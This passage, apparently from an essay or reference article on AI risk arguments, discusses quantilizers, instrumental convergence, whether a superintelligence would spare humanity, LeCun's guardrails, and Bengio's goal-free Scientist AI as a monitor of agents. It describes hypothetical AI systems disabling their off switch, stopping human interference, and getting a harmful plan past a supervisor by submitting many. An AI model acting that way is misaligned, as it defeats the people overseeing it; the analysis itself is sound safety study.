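| | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 1% | 10 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 |

The designers don't need to know which plan is harmful, so the method still works when premise 5 is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A quantilizer asked for coffee is also unlikely to build a maximiser, if people asked for coffee rarely build one.

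The bound offers little protection if the base distribution is itself harmful, and it weakens quickly when the system makes many decisions. With *q* = 0.1, each choice can be up to ten times as likely as it would be for a person. A particular sequence of ten choices can therefore be up to ten billion times as likely, so an accident with a one-in-ten-billion chance could become certain. Keeping the bound tight also makes the system less useful. If only one in a million ordinary attempts would cure a disease, *q* has to be about a millionth for the system to find the cure reliably, and the bound then allows up to a million times the ordinary harm.

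*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on what the objective leaves out. It holds if there is a limit to how much better the omitted factors could make an action. If the only limit is on how much worse they could make it, either plain imitation of the demonstrations or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilization. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

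He then tried quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, the designers wanted a simulated robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and the fully optimised version leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

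Giving up maximisation doesn't completely remove convergent sub-goals. In Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example, even a player that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three. Removing those sub-goals completely might not be desirable either. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022) argues that people want AI systems to be good at the steps that most tasks share, such as earning money. Erik Jenner replied in the comments that a task may need some resources without needing unlimited ones. A system that develops new materials needs laboratories and computers. Stopping people from interfering would further raise its chance of success, but we would happily accept a lower chance to avoid that.

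### Would a little care be enough?

Thorstad cares about things besides money, so he doesn't rob banks. A superintelligence might likewise care a little about people, along with many other things, but it isn't obvious how much it would have to care about them to be restrained.

Yudkowsky's essay deals with a superintelligence that doesn't care about us at all. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he rejects the argument that it would leave us alone because resources are so plentiful. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky answers that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, won't hand over $77 just because it is the same fraction of his wealth. He also draws a comparison with the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn even when it would win without it. A version that let its opponent take a pawn or two would not be any simpler to build.

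This argument is persuasive if the system places no value on people, but the same arithmetic can favour sparing us if it places some value on them. If losing humanity would be worse for the system than losing one part in 2.2 billion of everything else it could achieve, even a maximiser would do better to leave us our sunlight. Yudkowsky accepts that a system that wanted to keep people alive could easily spare the resources, but he doesn't believe that developers know how to make it want to.

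However, sunlight may not be the system's main loss. If free people had a 1% chance of stopping the system for good, leaving them free would reduce what it expected to achieve by about 1%, so it would have to care about them enough to accept that loss. It would also have to care about the right thing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent valued the bits in a region and still rearranged them. A system that cared slightly about human survival might keep a few of us somewhere safe, using few resources.

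The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because how hard a winning engine pursues small advantages depends on how its objective scores them. Stockfish holds on to its pawns because its evaluation scores it higher for doing so. AlphaZero, whose reward depended only on the result, sometimes threw away its queen in positions it was already winning. A programmer could also make Stockfish give up a pawn whenever it was far enough ahead, with little risk of losing.

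A system with many values also differs from a chess engine because it has to weigh them against each other, while the engine values only winning. Yudkowsky expects training to produce a messy set of values, perhaps a utility function "with a hundred pieces". He argues that at least one piece would probably be open-ended, so the system could always do slightly better with more energy. That would give it a reason to want all of the Sun's energy. But that piece wouldn't necessarily outweigh the other 99. If one of the others were a real concern for people, taking the last of the sunlight would do more harm than good by the system's own values. The outcome depends on what the pieces are and how much weight each one has, not just on how many there are.

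### Guardrails and machines without goals

Two pioneers of deep learning have proposed designs that deal with these problems differently. Yann LeCun's machine would plan by searching for actions that its world model predicts will achieve a task with the smallest penalty. Some penalties would be built in, and training could not change them. LeCun calls these guardrails, and in 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as two of the most important.

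This design keeps the search for useful means but is meant to make premise 6 false by construction. A working guardrail would stop the coffee robot from disabling its switch, however much time that saved. But designers have to translate a term such as "empathy" into something the machine can compute, and the planner will look for whatever scores well on that computation. A better planner is more likely to find any gap the guardrail leaves.

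Yoshua Bengio would rather give up premise 1. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The system would propose explanations of what it observes and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would have no reason to protect itself, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. It also couldn't carry out tasks such as running a company or delivering coffee.

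Bengio suggests using the Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The agent would still have goals, so this relies on the supervisor judging harm accurately even when the agent searches for plans it will approve. If the supervisor wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors were independent, an agent that submitted 10,000 harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.
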